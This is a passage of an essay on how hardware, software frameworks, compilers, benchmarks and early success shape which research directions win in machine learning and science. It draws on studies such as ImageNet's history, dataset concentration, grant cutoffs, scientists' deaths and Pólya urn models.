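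Programming languages favoured some research directions over others long before GPUs. LISP and Prolog suited symbolic AI, and Hooker reports that AI researchers preferred them until the mid-1990s. Neural networks were cumbersome to write in either, so most people who worked on them used low-level languages such as C++. They had no clearly suitable language until Matlab, whose neural network tools Hooker dates to 1992. A better set of tools began to form in 2002 with LUSH and Torch, after which PyTorch is named.

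Hooker concludes that it is hard to separate the long popularity of symbolic AI from how well it fitted the available languages and machines. This is plausible, but the influence ran in both directions. John McCarthy designed LISP in the late 1950s for the kind of symbolic reasoning he wanted to study, so the research direction produced the language, which later gave researchers a reason to stay in it. Writing a neural network in C++ was also tedious but possible. Researchers trained convolutional networks in 1989, well before any of these tools existed. The lack of a good language probably kept newcomers and students away more than it hindered the few researchers already committed.

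### Moving code to another chip

Frameworks are supposed to let the same program run on different chips. *The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they do. It measured a problem that Hooker, a co-author, had complained about in an earlier essay without giving figures.

The team tested individual functions instead of complete programs, because popular programs would have favoured popular ideas. For each of three frameworks, they took the 20 functions used most often in a collection of about 22 million Python files and added a random sample from every level of popularity. After excluding unsuitable cases, they had 63 to 65 functions per framework. They ran the frameworks' own tests for these functions on an NVIDIA T4 GPU and on a TPU, Google's chip for neural networks. In the table, a function counts as failed if any of its tests did not run. The last column covers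 only tests that ran on both chips.

| Framework | Failed on the GPU | Failed on the TPU | Slower on the TPU than on the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

In PyTorch, 81.4% of the functions were more than ten times slower on the TPU than on the GPU, but the slowdown varied widely. Two-dimensional convolution took 46 milliseconds on the GPU and 67 on the TPU, less than 50% longer. Sorting a list and returning the positions of its items took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 on the TPU, about 6,000 times as long. Switching to the TPU would therefore have been much harder for a researcher whose idea depended on sorting than for one whose idea was based on convolutions.

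The most extreme ratios probably exaggerate what a researcher would have experienced. The tests were short, so fixed overhead had a large effect on the results. Mince and colleagues point out that the TPU software recompiled its kernels whenever the size of the data changed, and that PyTorch did not prepare the next input while the TPU was still computing. A training run that repeats the same operations for days would spread some of this overhead over many steps. The failures are harder to discount, because the most common cause was a missing kernel for that operation, or for that type of input, on the chip being tested.

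In PyTorch, 46% of the top 20 functions failed on the TPU, about the same as in the whole sample. In TensorFlow, the top 20 failed more often on the GPU than the other functions did. Mince and colleagues had expected developers to support the most used functions first. Whether a framework's developers had designed it for the chip mattered more than how much a function was used. Google built JAX around XLA, its compiler for TPUs, while PyTorch's support for XLA came later, in a separate library. Even widely used software gets this support only if someone decides to invest in it, and Google had a stronger reason to do so for its own framework.

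These results are out of date, since they describe software from 2022 and 2023 and chips that were already several years old. They also measure how hard it is to change chips, which is only part of what makes it hard to change research ideas.

### Compilers and programmable kernels

A good compiler could give everyone access to the fast path by turning any formula into a fast kernel, so that a new operation would no longer need its own team of specialists. *Tensor Comprehensions* (Vasilache, Zinenko and colleagues, 2018) presented one of the first serious attempts at such a compiler for machine learning. A researcher writes an operation in a notation close to mathematics, with no instructions about how to run it. According to Facebook's 2018 announcement, the system then generates a GPU kernel, fuses operations and manages fast memory automatically. To find a good kernel, it measures a population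 of candidates on the GPU, keeps the fastest and recombines their settings for the next round.

Nair and Jiang's project shows how far compilers had come by 2018. The compiler made one step of the capsule routing five times as fast and another more than four times as fast, mainly through fusion. But it failed on the capsule convolution, where its search hung. It also handled the backward pass poorly. This is the part of training that works out how each weight affected the error. Frameworks already contain a backward pass for every standard operation, but Nair and Jiang had to write their own. With the backward pass included, the routing step that had become five times as fast was eight times slower than before. None of their compiled kernels was therefore useful for training, which researchers need to do to find out whether an idea works.

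*ISA Mapper* (2018) presents another compiler with similar strengths and compares its kernels with those of a hand-tuned library. The library could be over five times as fast for sizes that its programmers had tuned it for, but the compiler's kernels were significantly faster for some shapes that did not suit the library's method. Compilers help most with operations that nobody has tuned yet, which is where a new research direction starts, but they don't make those operations as fast as the tuned ones that an established direction uses.

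Today's tools remove several of the old obstacles. Triton, which OpenAI released in 2021, lets programmers write a GPU kernel in a language similar to Python. They describe what happens to a whole tile of numbers, and the compiler manages the individual threads. `torch.compile`, which arrived with PyTorch 2 in 2023, records the operations in an ordinary PyTorch program, fuses neighbouring ones and generates Triton kernels for them, including the backward pass. It is well suited to a function such as squash, which combines simple steps on each number with sums over short vectors. A researcher can now get a reasonably efficient version of squash without writing any GPU code.

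PyTorch's FlexAttention, from 2024, applies the same idea to attention. The researcher writes a short function that changes the score for a pair of words, for example to lower it with distance or to ignore pairs from different documents. The compiler inserts this function into a ready-made fused kernel. Researchers can now easily test many variants of attention that would once have needed their own kernels. But because the template is for attention, the tool helps researchers modify the dominant design, not replace it.

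Some methods still benefit less from compilation. When a program branches on a value it has just computed, `torch.compile` often has to split the program there and return to Python, which prevents fusion across the break. Methods that access memory irregularly gain little from fusion anyway, because they spend most of their time fetching data.

Compiled code can also be much slower than the best kernels. The Triton version of attention, for example, took up to 2.7 times as long as FlashAttention-4. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) found a larger gap after generating and testing many candidate kernels for 235 programming problems. On average, its best kernels were 11.2 times as fast as the output of `torch.compile` on the same B200 chips. About 45% of these best kernels contained code in CUDA or PTX, NVIDIA's own lower-level languages. The comparison favors the project, which did its own timing,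 used the compiler's default setting and kept only the best kernel for each problem. Still, the gap is larger than most of the differences in merit that researchers hope to detect. The first 2% of the candidates brought 81% of the gain.

Adapting code to accelerators is still a problem in well-established fields too. In *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem*, Behler, Ceriotti and colleagues (2026) list it among the practical challenges of simulating matter at the atomic level, a field that has had mature software for decades.

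A researcher who tests a new operation usually compares a compiled version of it with a standard operation from a hand-tuned library. Running the standard operation through the same compiler as well would take little extra work and make the comparison fairer, because it would show how much of the difference comes from the library. In the convolution that Barham and Isard tried, the library accounted for a factor of eight.

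## Benchmarks and datasets as shared investment

Researchers with a working program still have to convince others that their method is good. In machine learning they usually do this with a benchmark. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a benchmark has four parts: a problem that specifies what a program must predict, a dataset split into a training set and an evaluation set, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score. In MNIST, an early example, programs learn to read handwritten digits from the training images, and their score is their accuracy on the evaluation images.

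Each part of a benchmark saves its users work. Its creators have collected and labelled the data. The leaderboard shows how well other methods do, so researchers don't have to rerun them, and reviewers know what a good score looks like. A researcher whose method fits the benchmark may only have to run their own experiment, while someone who studies a different problem has to build a dataset, run competing methods on it and persuade reviewers that the result matters.

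In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) write that every machine learning researcher eventually receives a review complaining that a method lacks results on some well-known dataset. They checked the papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and all of them reported results on GLUE, a collection of language tests.

The more a benchmark is used, the more it helps the approaches already developed on it. Researchers copy settings and code from earlier successes, and many start from a successful model's trained weights. A new approach has none of this to build on. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues point out in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (2026) that its supporters must recreate much of it, including years of tuning, just to make the approach comparable.

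### ImageNet, from release to dominance

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, first appeared in 2009. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, report that it came to hold 1.3 million images, far more than any earlier academic dataset. Labelling so many had been too expensive until ImageNet's makers hired workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Researchers could pay less than the minimum wage there, so the workers bore part of the dataset's cost.

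According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the ImageNet contest ran from 2010 to 2017. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won with an error rate more than ten percentage points below any competitor's. Koch and Peterson describe its design as nearly identical to that of LeNet, a 1989 network, but AlexNet had 60 million weights instead of about 10,000. GPUs made training a network of this size possible, and ImageNet supplied enough examples to make the size worthwhile.

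Other researchers reacted quickly. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats 2013 as the first year of the shift to deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Also in 2013, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded a conference on deep learning.

ImageNet's makers had introduced it for recognising and locating objects, but researchers then began to use it for other problems, including image generation. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, found that only 7.49% of papers on image generation tested their methods on datasets made for that purpose. It made sense for each paper to borrow a dataset that every reader knew.

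Researchers kept using ImageNet despite its faults. Dehghani and colleagues cite a finding that 6% of ImageNet's validation examples have label errors, and that correcting such errors can change the ranking of models with similar scores. They also list several later robustness tests, such as ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, whose makers extended ImageNet instead of starting over.

### How concentrated dataset use became

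Koch and colleagues measured whether other parts of machine learning had also come to depend on a few datasets. They used Papers With Code, a catalogue compiled by volunteers and Facebook's AI researchers. Their main analysis covers 26,691 papers and 2,063 datasets from 133 research tasks, such as face recognition, and follows the trend from 2015 to 2020.

Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If researchers have used *n* datasets x_1, x_2, …, x_n times, the version corrected for small samples is

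G = Σ|x_i − x_j| / (2(n − 1) · Σx_i)

where the sum on top runs over all pairs of datasets, counting each pair in both orders. G is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. Suppose the papers on some task use four datasets 70, 10, 10 and 10 times. Three pairs differ, each by 60, so the top sum is 2 × 3 × 60 = 360, and G is 360 / (2 × 3 × 100) = 0.60.

The median task in 2020 also had a G of 0.60. Koch and colleagues estimate that G rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, after adjusting for the size and age of each task. The trend was weaker in language processing, where whether G rose or fell depended on the statistical model.

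A shortage of datasets does not explain the concentration. In the median task, researchers had created 62.5% of the datasets specifically for that task, yet 57.8% of the time they used one borrowed from another task.

Koch and colleagues assigned each dataset to its last author's institution and examined 43,140 dataset uses. More than half involved datasets from twelve institutions, which they describe as elite and primarily Western. Those institutions therefore had considerable influence over which problems were easy to study.

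However, the Gini coefficient can rise for a harmless reason. If researchers added ten new datasets to the example above and used each once, G would rise from 0.60 to 0.80, although the leading dataset's share would fall from 70% to 64%. Koch and colleagues report that the trend is largely robust to their choice of measure, so rarely used new datasets are probably not the main explanation. They also note that a new benchmark needs many users before anyone can tell whether it is good. The study counts datasets, so it can't show whether the methods tested on them became more alike.

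### How the choice of tasks can change the winner

When a field relies on a few tests, their contents matter a great deal. Many benchmarks combine several tasks and rank models by their average score. Dehghani and colleagues took the scores of more than 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, and recomputed the ranking for each of the 70 possible selections of four tasks. Six different models came first, depending on the selection, and there were almost 60 different orders for the top three places.

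Dehghani and colleagues found that removing one of the tasks in Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that process long inputs, could change which models led the ranking. Of the eleven models ranked, the one they label B came first on the full score. Without ListOps, a task in which models work out nested calculations on lists of digits, B fell to third behind S and P, neither of which had been in the top three before. When they instead left out text classification, document retrieval or path tracing, B stayed first or second.

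ListOps could have this effect because the overall score is an average of five tasks. A model that scores 20 points below its rivals on one task loses four points overall, which can outweigh small leads on the other tasks.

These results mainly show that rankings of similar models are fragile. Most of the models in both comparisons were variants of the transformer, and ranks do not show how close the scores were. SuperGLUE's ranking was also fairly stable in one respect, since nearly 50 of its models never came first in any selection of four tasks.

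GLUE illustrates how a benchmark can affect competition between research directions. Dehghani and colleagues found that seven of its eight tasks require a model to relate two or more texts to each other. Attention does this directly, so the format gives transformers an advantage that has little to do with how well they represent language. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that other, equally practical tasks might have encouraged work on convolutional language models. This is plausible, but it remains a conjecture about research that hardly anyone did.

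The choice of tasks also determines what a response curve measures. If a curve shows the percentage of test problems solved, replacing the problems will change it and may change which of two curves is higher. A claim about intrinsic merit therefore needs to specify both the tasks and the level of investment.

### Did benchmarks create a monoculture?

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking helped deep learning take over AI research as a whole. They interviewed 45 people, searched archives, and used 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018 to estimate how often researchers published on five approaches.

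Until benchmarks appeared in the 1980s, leading AI researchers disagreed about what intelligence was and had no agreed way to compare their programs. DARPA, the American defence research agency, funded much of this work and could hardly tell which projects were succeeding. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager, proposed contests in speech recognition. Programs would transcribe recordings that their designers had not seen, and the designers of the program that got the most words right would win a grant.

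In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical model from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical model won decisively. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering".

Contests of this kind spread to other problems, and record scores eventually became almost a requirement for publication at the main conferences. But for about 25 years, several approaches thrived at the same time. Neural networks, decision trees, Bayesian networks and support vector machines (a method with attractive mathematical guarantees) all had reasonably competitive accuracy, and reviewers also cared about theory and efficiency. Papers often included learning curves, which show how accuracy rises with the number of training examples, so a method could stand out by learning from little data.

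This changed after 2012, because neural networks gained more than their rivals from GPUs and large datasets. Tables that listed only accuracy largely replaced learning curves. Papers on deep learning multiplied, while the number of papers on other approaches stayed roughly constant, so their share of the field shrank. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to career incentives. If a paper needs a record score, the safest plan is to make a small change to the method that holds the current record.

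*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* covers the same history and adds that deep learning made benchmarks more important. Large networks are opaque and hard to judge by theory or explanation, so researchers rely more on scores, which in turn favour large networks.

Benchmarks alone cannot have caused the monoculture, since they had coexisted with many approaches for a quarter-century. Koch and Peterson accept this and attribute much of it to hardware, data and the technology companies that owned both. The publication counts also fit a simpler explanation, that researchers moved to deep learning because it was better at tasks they cared about.

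Benchmarks have also helped researchers escape earlier lock-ins. Symbolic AI had the languages, the machines and DARPA's support when a statistical model beat it in 1987, and neural networks were out of fashion when AlexNet won. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning" and says that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, its acceptance might have taken many more years. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt accepts the ethical case against benchmarks but regards their success in driving progress as undeniable. Koch and Peterson also concede that AI made its most dramatic progress after it accepted outside tests, and they consider it unanswerable whether monocultures are better or worse at producing knowledge.

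Benchmarks can both entrench a research direction and help to displace it, because a leaderboard shows only present results. In the invented comparison of directions A and B, the leaderboard ranks B lower while A is ahead, even though B has the steeper slope, so B's next few units of investment have to be made for other reasons. Once B has overtaken A, the same leaderboard makes B's advantage obvious to everyone.

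Two cases from Lotfi and colleagues fit this pattern. Support vector machines looked stronger than neural networks on the benchmarks of the late 1990s, and researchers moved to them. Neural machine translation existed by 1997, long before it displaced statistical systems, and benchmarks quickly confirmed its advantage once hardware, data and training methods had improved. But those improvements came largely from elsewhere, including the video game market, which had paid for the development of GPUs.

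### A particular test, or the habit of scoring

Hard tests for language models now often last only a year or two before the leading models approach the maximum score. Lotfi and colleagues cite a study of sixty benchmarks in which this was the norm, and say that researchers respond by making new tests. Because the field replaces its tests so often, it is unlikely to be locked into any one of them.

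Recent data on language models and other generative systems support this. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the 231 benchmarks that eleven developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in only one announcement. The very few in wide use included GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), LiveCodeBench (programming) and AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition). Companies choose which scores to advertise, so these figures are not comparable with the Gini coefficients for research papers. Still, they suggest that a lack of shared tests may now be a bigger problem for buyers of the largest models than dependence on a few tests.

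The popular benchmarks are less varied in what they test. By Baack and colleagues' classification, ten of the top fifteen include mathematics, and three of the other five test programming. Computers can check many answers in both subjects. Industry also has a growing part in writing the tests. Among benchmarks from 2025 that Western developers highlighted, 64.5% of author affiliations were with industry.

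Lotfi and colleagues blame the habit of treating scores as the main proof of worth, whichever test they come from. They quote Benjamin Recht, who compares machine learning to a huge genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly varies its best candidates. He says it "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible" and ignores the rest. AI agents that automatically optimize a single score could strengthen the habit. Lotfi and colleagues worry most about questions such as whether a system is safe or interpretable, because people must agree on what counts as success before anyone can score it.

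One of their own examples shows that the habit has limits. The 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, in which two networks compete and one learns to produce realistic images, did not claim better results than existing methods. A reviewer doubted that it was strong enough, but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

Some neglected qualities are also easy to score. For example, a benchmark that limits the amount of training data would encourage work on methods that learn from few examples, as learning curves once did. It would do little for a method that does not yet score well on anything. Supporters of such a method would still need reviewers and funders willing to judge it without relying on scores.

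## Natural experiments on whether tools and early success steer research

In the histories of GPUs, frameworks and ImageNet, good tools and good results usually went together. But this would also happen if the merit of the methods explained both, since engineers build tools for methods they expect to work, and researchers move to methods that do work.

A natural experiment can help separate these explanations. In such an experiment, an event gives one group of researchers a tool or an early success for reasons unrelated to the merit of their ideas, and economists compare that group with similar researchers whom the event did not affect. If the two groups then make different choices, the event probably caused the difference.

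Natural experiments can show that tools and early success steer research effort, but not that they steer it wrongly. If a cheap camera appears and half a field takes up problems that need cameras, the camera clearly caused the move, but the field may still be better off.

### A game accessory and a patented mouse

In November 2010 Microsoft began selling the Kinect, a $150 accessory that let people play Xbox games by moving their bodies. It combined a depth camera with software that located a player's joints. Researchers who studied motion had previously needed much more expensive equipment or had to write their own tracking software. Within days, hobbyists worked out how to connect a Kinect to an ordinary computer, and laboratories began to use it. Microsoft had designed it for home gaming, so its release date had little to do with how promising motion-sensing research was at the time.

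Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories*, studied how the Kinect affected the work of computer scientists and electrical engineers. They used topic modelling, in which a program groups words that tend to occur together into topics and describes each paper as a mixture of those topics. By this measure, a researcher whose papers change from 80% speech and 20% vision to the reverse has moved a long way. Furman and Teodoridis found that researchers produced more after the Kinect arrived, and their topics became more varied and more distant from their earlier work. The effects were stronger among researchers who had not published on motion sensing before.

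So the Kinect, like the GPU, was built for gamers and changed what scientists worked on. Its arrival was accidental, but researchers chose whether to use it, and those who already wanted a change may have adopted it first.

Legal terms can also affect how easily researchers can use a tool. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two kinds of genetically engineered mice. Onco mice carry a gene that makes them prone to cancer, while Cre-lox mice let biologists switch off a gene in only one tissue. DuPont's licences restricted how academics could share the mice and gave the company a claim on later discoveries. In the late 1990s the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, reached agreements with DuPont that relaxed these terms for academics, so the same mice became easier to use.

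Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, linked individual mice to scientific papers and tracked the research that followed. They compared mice covered by the agreements with engineered mice that were not, using a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change for covered mice) − (change for other mice)

Suppose follow-on papers rise from 10 to 15 a year for a covered mouse and from 10 to 12 for an uncovered one. The estimated effect is three papers a year, because two of the five extra papers would probably have appeared anyway.

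An earlier working paper by Murray and colleagues reports a significant increase in follow-on research, driven by a substantial rise in exploration of more diverse research paths. The published article adds that new researchers entered and that openness did not cause the drop in the creation of new mice that a defender of patents might have feared.

The comparison could exaggerate the gain. If a laboratory switched from an uncovered mouse to a covered one, it would lower one count and raise the other, so its move would count twice. Even so, the mice are a useful counterexample to the idea that better tools always narrow a field. Biologists can use an engineered mouse to study many questions, and the Kinect was similarly versatile. A fast program for attention helps with a much smaller set of ideas. Whether a tool concentrates research or spreads it out probably depends on how many research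 directions it helps and who has access to it.

### Running the same history eight times

The most direct way to test the effect of early success would be to repeat history several times and see whether the same ideas won. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this with songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). Their study was a true experiment because they controlled what each participant saw.

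Salganik, Dodds and Watts recruited 14,341 people to a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to songs, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the titles and bands. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with no downloads, so any difference between the worlds had to come from chance and from people influencing one another.

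The experiment measured each song's appeal by the choices of people who saw no download counts. The best songs by this measure rarely did badly in the eight worlds and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could finish almost anywhere. "Lockdown", by 52metro, ranked 26th in appeal but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the five most appealing had only about a 50% chance of finishing in a world's top five.

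Salganik and colleagues also varied the strength of the influence. The weaker version of the site showed the songs in a grid in random order, with their download counts, while the stronger version listed them from most to least downloaded. The stronger version made success more unequal and harder to predict, much as in an urn where each draw adds another ball of the colour drawn.

Salganik and Watts then tested whether a false lead could become a real one. In *Leading the Herd astray*, an experiment with 12,207 participants, they let a popularity ranking form and then reversed it, so that newcomers saw the least popular song as the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs recovered, and people downloaded fewer songs overall, presumably because the list pointed them to music they didn't like.

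These experiments are good evidence that early success can raise an option above better ones, at least when the difference in quality is moderate. They are weaker evidence about research, because downloading a song takes almost no effort, while researchers may spend years on a direction and so have reason to examine it first. But a research direction, unlike a song, often improves as more people take it up, so its early lead may be harder to reverse.

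### Grants just above and below the line

The effect of early success in science is harder to isolate, because good researchers tend to win prizes and then go on to do good work. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the name "Matthew effect" to the advantage that success itself brings, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have are given more.

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) measured the effect of early success with data from the Netherlands. The main Dutch research funder offers recent PhDs a grant called the Veni, worth €250,000. Committees rank the applicants and fund everyone above a cut-off. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off have nearly the same score, so which of them win is close to chance. Comparing these two groups is called a regression discontinuity design.

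The funder's mid-career grant later went to 26% of applicants who narrowly won a Veni and 10% of those who narrowly missed one. The gap in later funding reached about €40,000 after four years and €180,000 after eight, not counting the Veni itself. Ten to sixteen years after the competition, 28% of the narrow winners were full professors, compared with 19% of the narrow losers.

Bol and colleagues found no sign that the grant had made the winners better scientists, since publications and citations did not jump at the cut-off either before or after the competition. Part of the gap arose because 59% of the narrow winners applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 40% of the narrow losers. The success rates among those who applied work out to about 44% for the winners and 25% for the losers. The earlier grant may have impressed the reviewers, or the winners may have had more time to write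 a strong proposal.

The effect seems to be smaller elsewhere. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis with fourteen programmes from six funders in Europe and North America. Across all applicants, 26% of those with an early grant later won another, compared with 15% of those without. Near the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%. Traag and colleagues estimate that the early grant itself raised the chance of a later one by about 3 percentage points, with a roughly 9% probability that it gave no advantage. They attribute most of the remaining difference to stronger applicants winning more grants.

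Most of the six funders had no strict cut-off, so Traag and colleagues had to estimate one. They also could not follow applicants who moved to another funder. Their results are therefore less precise than the Dutch ones, but they suggest that the Dutch effect is unusually large. A more detailed statistical model indicated that early winners were more likely to apply again, with 36% doing so within five years, compared with 29% of similar applicants without a grant. It did not indicate that reviewers gave early winners higher scores.

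Both studies tracked people but not what happened to their ideas. If rejected applicants stop applying, their ideas may lose support as well.

### Genes that biologists already know

The evidence that a field's early choices can last for decades comes mostly from biology. In *Too many roads not taken*, published in Nature in 2011, Aled Edwards and colleagues argued that mapping the human genome had done surprisingly little to change which proteins researchers studied. About three quarters of protein research still dealt with the 10% of proteins known before then.

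Edwards and colleagues thought tools were a large part of the reason. Their example was the nuclear receptors, a family of proteins that respond to hormones and related molecules. Biologists concentrated on the receptors that had a good chemical probe, a small molecule that reveals what a protein does by acting on it alone. This fits the idea that tools steer research, but chemists also have more reason to make probes for proteins that already interest people.

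In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) looked for causes of the differences in attention between genes that research could not have influenced. Their model used chemical, physical and biological properties of human genes, along with knowledge about related genes in laboratory animals, to accurately predict the number of papers on each gene, the year of the first one and the amount of NIH funding. They concluded that many of these properties had made genes easier to study with the methods of the 1980s and 1990s. For example, a protein is easier to isolate if cells make it in large amounts.

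Such properties could also indicate importance, since a protein that cells make in large amounts may do more. *Functionally Enigmatic Genes* (2014) gives some reason to doubt that importance is the whole explanation. It reports that more than a third of protein-coding genes had almost no literature, and that among genes active mainly in the brain, the most studied 5% accounted for about 70% of the relevant papers. The neglected genes had about as many connections to other genes, and about as many relatives in other species, as the famous ones. The main difference was that biologists had discovered the famous genes earlier.

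Modern genome-wide experiments provide a better test because they measure thousands of genes at once, with about equal effort on each. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (2024) notes that little-studied genes are frequent hits in these experiments. Biologists overlook them when they summarise the results and write the paper, highlighting genes that are already well known, and later studies keep the same focus.

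The habit persisted even with COVID-19, a new disease. Genome-wide data soon pointed to human genes that might affect it, but according to *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns*, researchers ignored these genes unless they had already studied them more than other genes before the pandemic. However, the analysis dates from early in the pandemic and could not determine how much each gene mattered for the disease.

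A hit is also only preliminary evidence, and following it up may require an antibody or a mouse model that exists only for a well-known gene. A biologist with one year of funding may sensibly choose that gene. The gene studies are therefore quite good evidence that past investment still influences which genes researchers study, even when new evidence points to others. They do not establish that studying the neglected genes would have led to better medicine.

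### After a leading scientist dies

A dominant research direction may persist because of the people who lead it. The physicist Max Planck remarked that new scientific truths are accepted when their opponents die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this claim by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research.

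Azoulay and colleagues call each of these scientists a star. They took the papers from the last five years of each star's life on which the star was last author, the position for the head of the laboratory. A search algorithm then used keywords, titles and abstracts to find articles related to each paper, and these articles formed a subfield, typically of several dozen papers. For comparison, they built subfields around papers by living stars of similar age. These papers had appeared in the same journal and year and had similar numbers of authors and citations. They compared 3,076 subfields that lost a star with 31,142 that did not.

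After a star's death, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. These counts exclude the star's own papers. Because collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers before the death, total output rose by roughly 5%, though this estimate is imprecise enough that there may have been no change. Both shifts grew over the following years.

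The 8.6% rise is relative to the comparison group, so it doesn't mean that these subfields were growing. Most subfields in the study, with or without a death, peaked about two years before the event and then declined. If outsiders' papers fell from 10 a year to 8 in the comparison group and from 10 to 8.7 after a death, the estimated increase would be about 9%.

Most of the additional papers came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield. They worked on its central questions but used ideas from elsewhere. The number of papers that cited none of the star's work rose by 16%, compared with 8% for those that cited some of it. Among papers by non-collaborators, the number in the most cited 1% for their year rose by 38%, while the number that were rarely cited hardly changed.

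Azoulay and colleagues looked for signs that the stars had used their power to keep outsiders away. Only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH funding panel in the five years before they died, and only three had edited a journal. Outsiders more likely stayed away because they did not want to compete with a famous scientist. The increase was 18% in the subfields of stars with above-median funding and only 1% in the others. It also seemed smaller where the star's collaborators held influential positions or controlled more of the subfield's grants, but many of these differences could be due to chance.

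A scientist's death leaves most of the published methods and tools in place, so the study isolates a social cause of lock-in better than the gene studies do. It may understate lock-in in fields with costly machines, because Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to be more likely to take over where access to specialised equipment is scarce.

The citations offer some evidence that the stars had been holding back better science, and the subfields that gained most had been losing momentum before the star died. But the newcomers did not publish more in total, because they wrote fewer papers in other subfields, and nobody knows what the unwritten papers would have contributed. Azoulay and colleagues also point out that a strong leader may help a young field by giving it shared methods, and that the prospect of leading a field may encourage scientists to take risks. They draw no policy conclusions.

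### Whether worse directions win

The studies with the best comparison groups mostly find moderate effects on research. Outsiders publish about 9% more papers after a star scientist dies, and an early grant raises the chance of a later one by 16 percentage points in the Netherlands but by perhaps 3 elsewhere. The concentration of research on familiar genes is far more extreme, but it is harder to separate the effects of early investment from real differences between genes, so the imbalance can't simply be attributed entirely to accident.

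Even moderate effects may matter if they last, and these do not fade quickly. The Dutch funding gap was still growing after eight years, and biologists' preference for familiar genes has persisted through several generations of laboratory equipment.

Only the music experiments show less appealing options beating more appealing ones, because only they include people who chose without seeing others' choices. The studies of science count papers, grants and citations, all of which tend to increase when a direction becomes popular. Genome-wide experiments come closest to an independent measure, but they identify promising genes rather than successful research programmes. To show that tools had steered a field wrongly, someone would need to find a direction that had lacked those tools by chance, give it the same investment as its rival and see whether it did better. None of these studies includes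 that last step.

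## Urn models of how early effort attracts more effort

Researchers can't rerun the history of a science, so they use a mathematical model, which they can run many times with the merit of each direction set in advance. The usual model is an urn of coloured balls. It shows how large an accidental lead can become, and how much the outcome depends on how strongly past effort attracts new effort.

### The Pólya urn

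A Pólya urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with an extra ball of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. George Pólya introduced the model partly to describe the spread of infectious disease (Pemantle, *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, 2007). In the research version, red balls stand for units of investment in direction A and black balls for units in direction B. The two directions have equal merit, and each newcomer picks one with a probability equal to its share of past investment.

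A and B are equally likely to win the first draw. If A wins, the urn holds two balls for A and one for B, so A has a 2/3 chance of winning the second draw. The probability that A wins both is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the same is true of B. The remaining 1/3 is the probability that each wins once. After two draws, then, A is equally likely to have one, two or three of the four balls. After three draws, A is equally likely to have one, two, three or four of the five, and the same pattern holds after every later draw.

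In the long run A's share settles to a fixed value, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100%. A and B each have a one in ten chance of ending above 90%, so in one history in five, one direction ends up with more than 90% of all investment even though the two are identical. Someone who saw only the sequence of draws could not tell whether early draws had attracted later ones or each direction had a fixed appeal from the start.

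Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski (1987), in *Non-Linear Urn Processes*, give an intuitive reason why A's share settles. If A has 60 of 100 balls, the next draw raises its share to 60.4% with probability 0.6 or lowers it to 59.4% with probability 0.4. The expected change is zero, and the changes shrink as the urn fills.

Early draws matter so much because the urn starts almost empty. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour instead, the chance that either direction ends above 90% falls from one in five to less than one in 100,000.

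### Merit and the strength of feedback

Real directions differ in merit, and newcomers may respond to past investment more or less strongly than in Pólya's urn. A more general model includes both. If directions A and B have received n_A and n_B units so far, the probability that A receives the next one is

P(A) = w_A · n_A^g / (w_A · n_A^g + w_B · n_B^g)

The weight *w* represents a direction's merit, but it actually measures how attractive the direction is to researchers at equal investment, which matches merit only if they judge it well. The exponent *g* sets the strength of the feedback. Pólya's urn is the case with equal weights and *g* = 1.

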